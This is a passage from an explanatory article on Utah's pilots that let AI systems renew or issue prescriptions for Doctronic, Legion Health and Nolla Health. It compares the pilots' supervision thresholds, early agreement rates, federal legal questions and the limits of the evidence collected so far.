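The office also feared that a strict requirement would shut out people with no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. But those patients could have taken the free video visit. The first option would have excluded only people who refused both, and its main drawback would probably have been the demand on Doctronic's physicians' time.

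The drug list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and kidney tests matter for patients who take it, according to the same memorandum. That doesn't quite fit the office's claim that the list already leaves out medicines that need routine blood tests. The office went on to propose blood tests for people taking certain blood thinners or chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. It also wanted Doctronic to ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding and recent procedures before every refill, start with a 30-day supply and arrange a physician's visit at about 90 days. The changes to Doctronic's contract the office has listed since then cover the review phases and the two deleted drugs, but not these checks or the proposal on records.

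### The first results

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its AI and its physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the service helped patients.

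In May, Utah published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians thought renewal was appropriate.

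That last figure allows for reasonable disagreement between physicians, but it can overstate the AI's performance, because a case still counts in the AI's favour if the first physician was right to hesitate and the second missed the problem.

Out of 1,000 requests at these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and neither physician would be satisfied with about 22. In the second phase, all 720 would go straight to the pharmacy. Many of the 22 patients might be safe, since a request for a blood test doesn't mean the drug is wrong, but the published rates don't show how many.

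Physicians also thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases that it declined to renew. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The office welcomed the caution and was in no hurry to reduce it. If Doctronic adjusts the system, the published agreement rates will describe the old version.

Doctronic's own physicians did all these reviews, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, according to the latest published account of its progress, from Fierce Healthcare.

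The original term ended in late October 2026. The contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the office's website lists up to two extensions. The office says that continuing would require a decision, and none had been publicly reported by early December. If the term was not extended, the promise not to enforce has lapsed, and prescription renewals by the AI alone would again risk a charge of unlicensed practice.

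### The federal position

Utah can suspend only its own rules. The Doctronic contract leaves federal law in force and makes the company responsible for getting any federal permission it needs. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised two unsettled questions about Utah's newest prescribing pilot: whether the software is a medical device that the FDA must review before it reaches patients, and whether only licensed humans may prescribe.

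Federal law excludes some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device, provided they can independently review the basis for its advice. Doctronic's first phase roughly fits this description, because a physician checks each recommendation. The third phase doesn't, because most patients would get the drug without a professional seeing the recommendation.

Federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed to administer the drug. Each of Doctronic's renewals carries a physician's name, which may satisfy that requirement, but a court could also ask whether that physician made any decision about the renewal.

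The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The company's position depends on a written promise from the state and an informal signal from the federal government. The FDA could change its mind, and whatever it does, an injured patient's lawyer could raise either question in a malpractice suit. The Healthy Technology Act would clarify that position if Congress passed it.

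### Psychiatric drugs and acne

Utah's later agreements have narrower scopes and clearer tests. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants, for people already taking them. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the system may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives). It must pass the patient to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, a severe side effect or pregnancy.

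Nolla Health's system goes further in one respect, because it can write a first prescription. An adult with acne sends photographs of their face and answers set questions. The AI chooses from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe tablets or treat severe acne, and it must stop if the patient is pregnant or breastfeeding. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

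| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Diagnose and treat acne that is not severe |
| Physicians approve in advance | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Physicians review afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals a month | A random monthly sample | A regular sample |
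| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the contract | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed reason to stop |

Legion fails its test if physicians disagree with more than four of the first 250 decisions or more than nine of the next 1,000. At Doctronic's 91% agreement rate, physicians would have questioned about 22 of 250 recommendations. The two companies may count disagreements differently, and Doctronic's drugs are far more varied, but a similar threshold would probably have kept Doctronic in its first phase.

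Nolla has a lower threshold to meet than Doctronic, although its task is harder. When Doctronic renews a drug, a clinician has already examined the patient and made a diagnosis. Nolla's AI has to make the diagnosis itself, and a spot that a patient takes for acne could be something else. But a mistaken acne cream is likely to do less harm than a mistaken blood thinner, and the patient can stop using it. Utah says it requires more evidence when the harm would be greater and harder to undo, and the two thresholds fit that rule.

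Accounts of Nolla's supervision differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician approving each early prescription, then daily reviews, then weekly samples. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes two independent physicians at the first stage, then weekly reviews, then monthly samples of at least 10%. It also says a severe injury or critical failure must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and must return the system to full physician review.

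Nolla's pilot runs until 5 October 2027. The company says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations. Utah has also approved refills by August AI and pelvic floor exercise plans by Expect Fitness, but neither pilot had begun when ASCO AI in Oncology reported on them in October.

### What the pilots take from scope-of-practice law

The pilots resemble a standing order much more than a nurse practitioner's licence. A physician's name is on every prescription, and the AI follows conditions that people wrote in advance. The office describes a renewal as a physician's order, given either directly or through a protocol. But hospital practitioners normally sign each use of a standing order, even if only afterwards, whereas in Doctronic's third phase no physician would look at 90–95% of the renewals.

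Utah requires more supervision of its AI systems than some states require of human practitioners. Missouri requires review of 10% of a nurse practitioner's charts for their whole career, however good the results. Utah starts with a review of every case and reduces the checks only as evidence accumulates. It also sets an end date and publishes the contracts.

Utah did not require anything like a licensing examination before Doctronic's pilot began. The company's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and planning treatment in urgent care is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug for another 90 days. Utah now says outside evaluators will vet new proposals.

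There is also no counterpart to professional discipline. If Utah ended its agreement with Doctronic over a serious fault, no national register would warn other states the way the National Practitioner Data Bank warns them about physicians. Doctronic has already spoken to regulators in Arizona, who would have to find out for themselves what happened in Utah.

The named prescriber is the weakest part of the design. Nurses who delegate must consider the patient's condition, and a board can discipline them if they don't. In the later phases, Doctronic's named physician doesn't have to know anything about a particular patient, and the Division has promised not to discipline them for that. The risk of losing a malpractice suit still gives the physician some reason to watch the system, but they have little opportunity to check individual cases.

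### What the data can establish

The first phase records what the AI proposed before anyone corrected it. With enough cases, the pilot can show which groups of drugs cause the most disagreement, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and whether the system stops when it should.

Agreement between the AI and a physician is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because both can miss the same information. Suppose a man asks to renew his metformin. A hospital test last month showed that his kidneys were failing, which can make metformin dangerous, but he hasn't seen the result. He truthfully reports no side effects, the label matches his name, and Surescripts shows the same dose. The AI recommends renewal. The physician reads the information that the AI collected and agrees, so Utah's figures would record a success.

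Reviewers could catch some of these cases by reading the full medical records of a random sample of patients. They should also judge some requests before seeing the AI's recommendation. That would reduce the automation bias that the American College of Physicians warned the board about.

Harm may also go unreported. Doctronic has to report an injury only if it learns of one, and a patient who bleeds on a blood thinner will probably go to a hospital that doesn't know about the pilot. With patients' consent, the state could check hospital records instead of waiting for complaints. Even then, serious errors may be too rare to appear. If physicians reviewed 1,250 renewals and found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as one in 400.

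The pilot also can't show whether patients do better with the AI than without it, because it has no comparison group. People who choose to renew prescriptions through an app may be younger, healthier or more organised than those who don't, or they may be worse off if they came because they had no doctor.

Utah could assign eligible applicants by lottery, half to the AI and half to a free video visit with a physician. After six months, the state would compare how many in each group were still taking their medicine. A few hundred patients might be enough to reveal a large difference. Detecting a difference in deaths or hospital admissions would take far more patients than a 12-month pilot is likely to attract.
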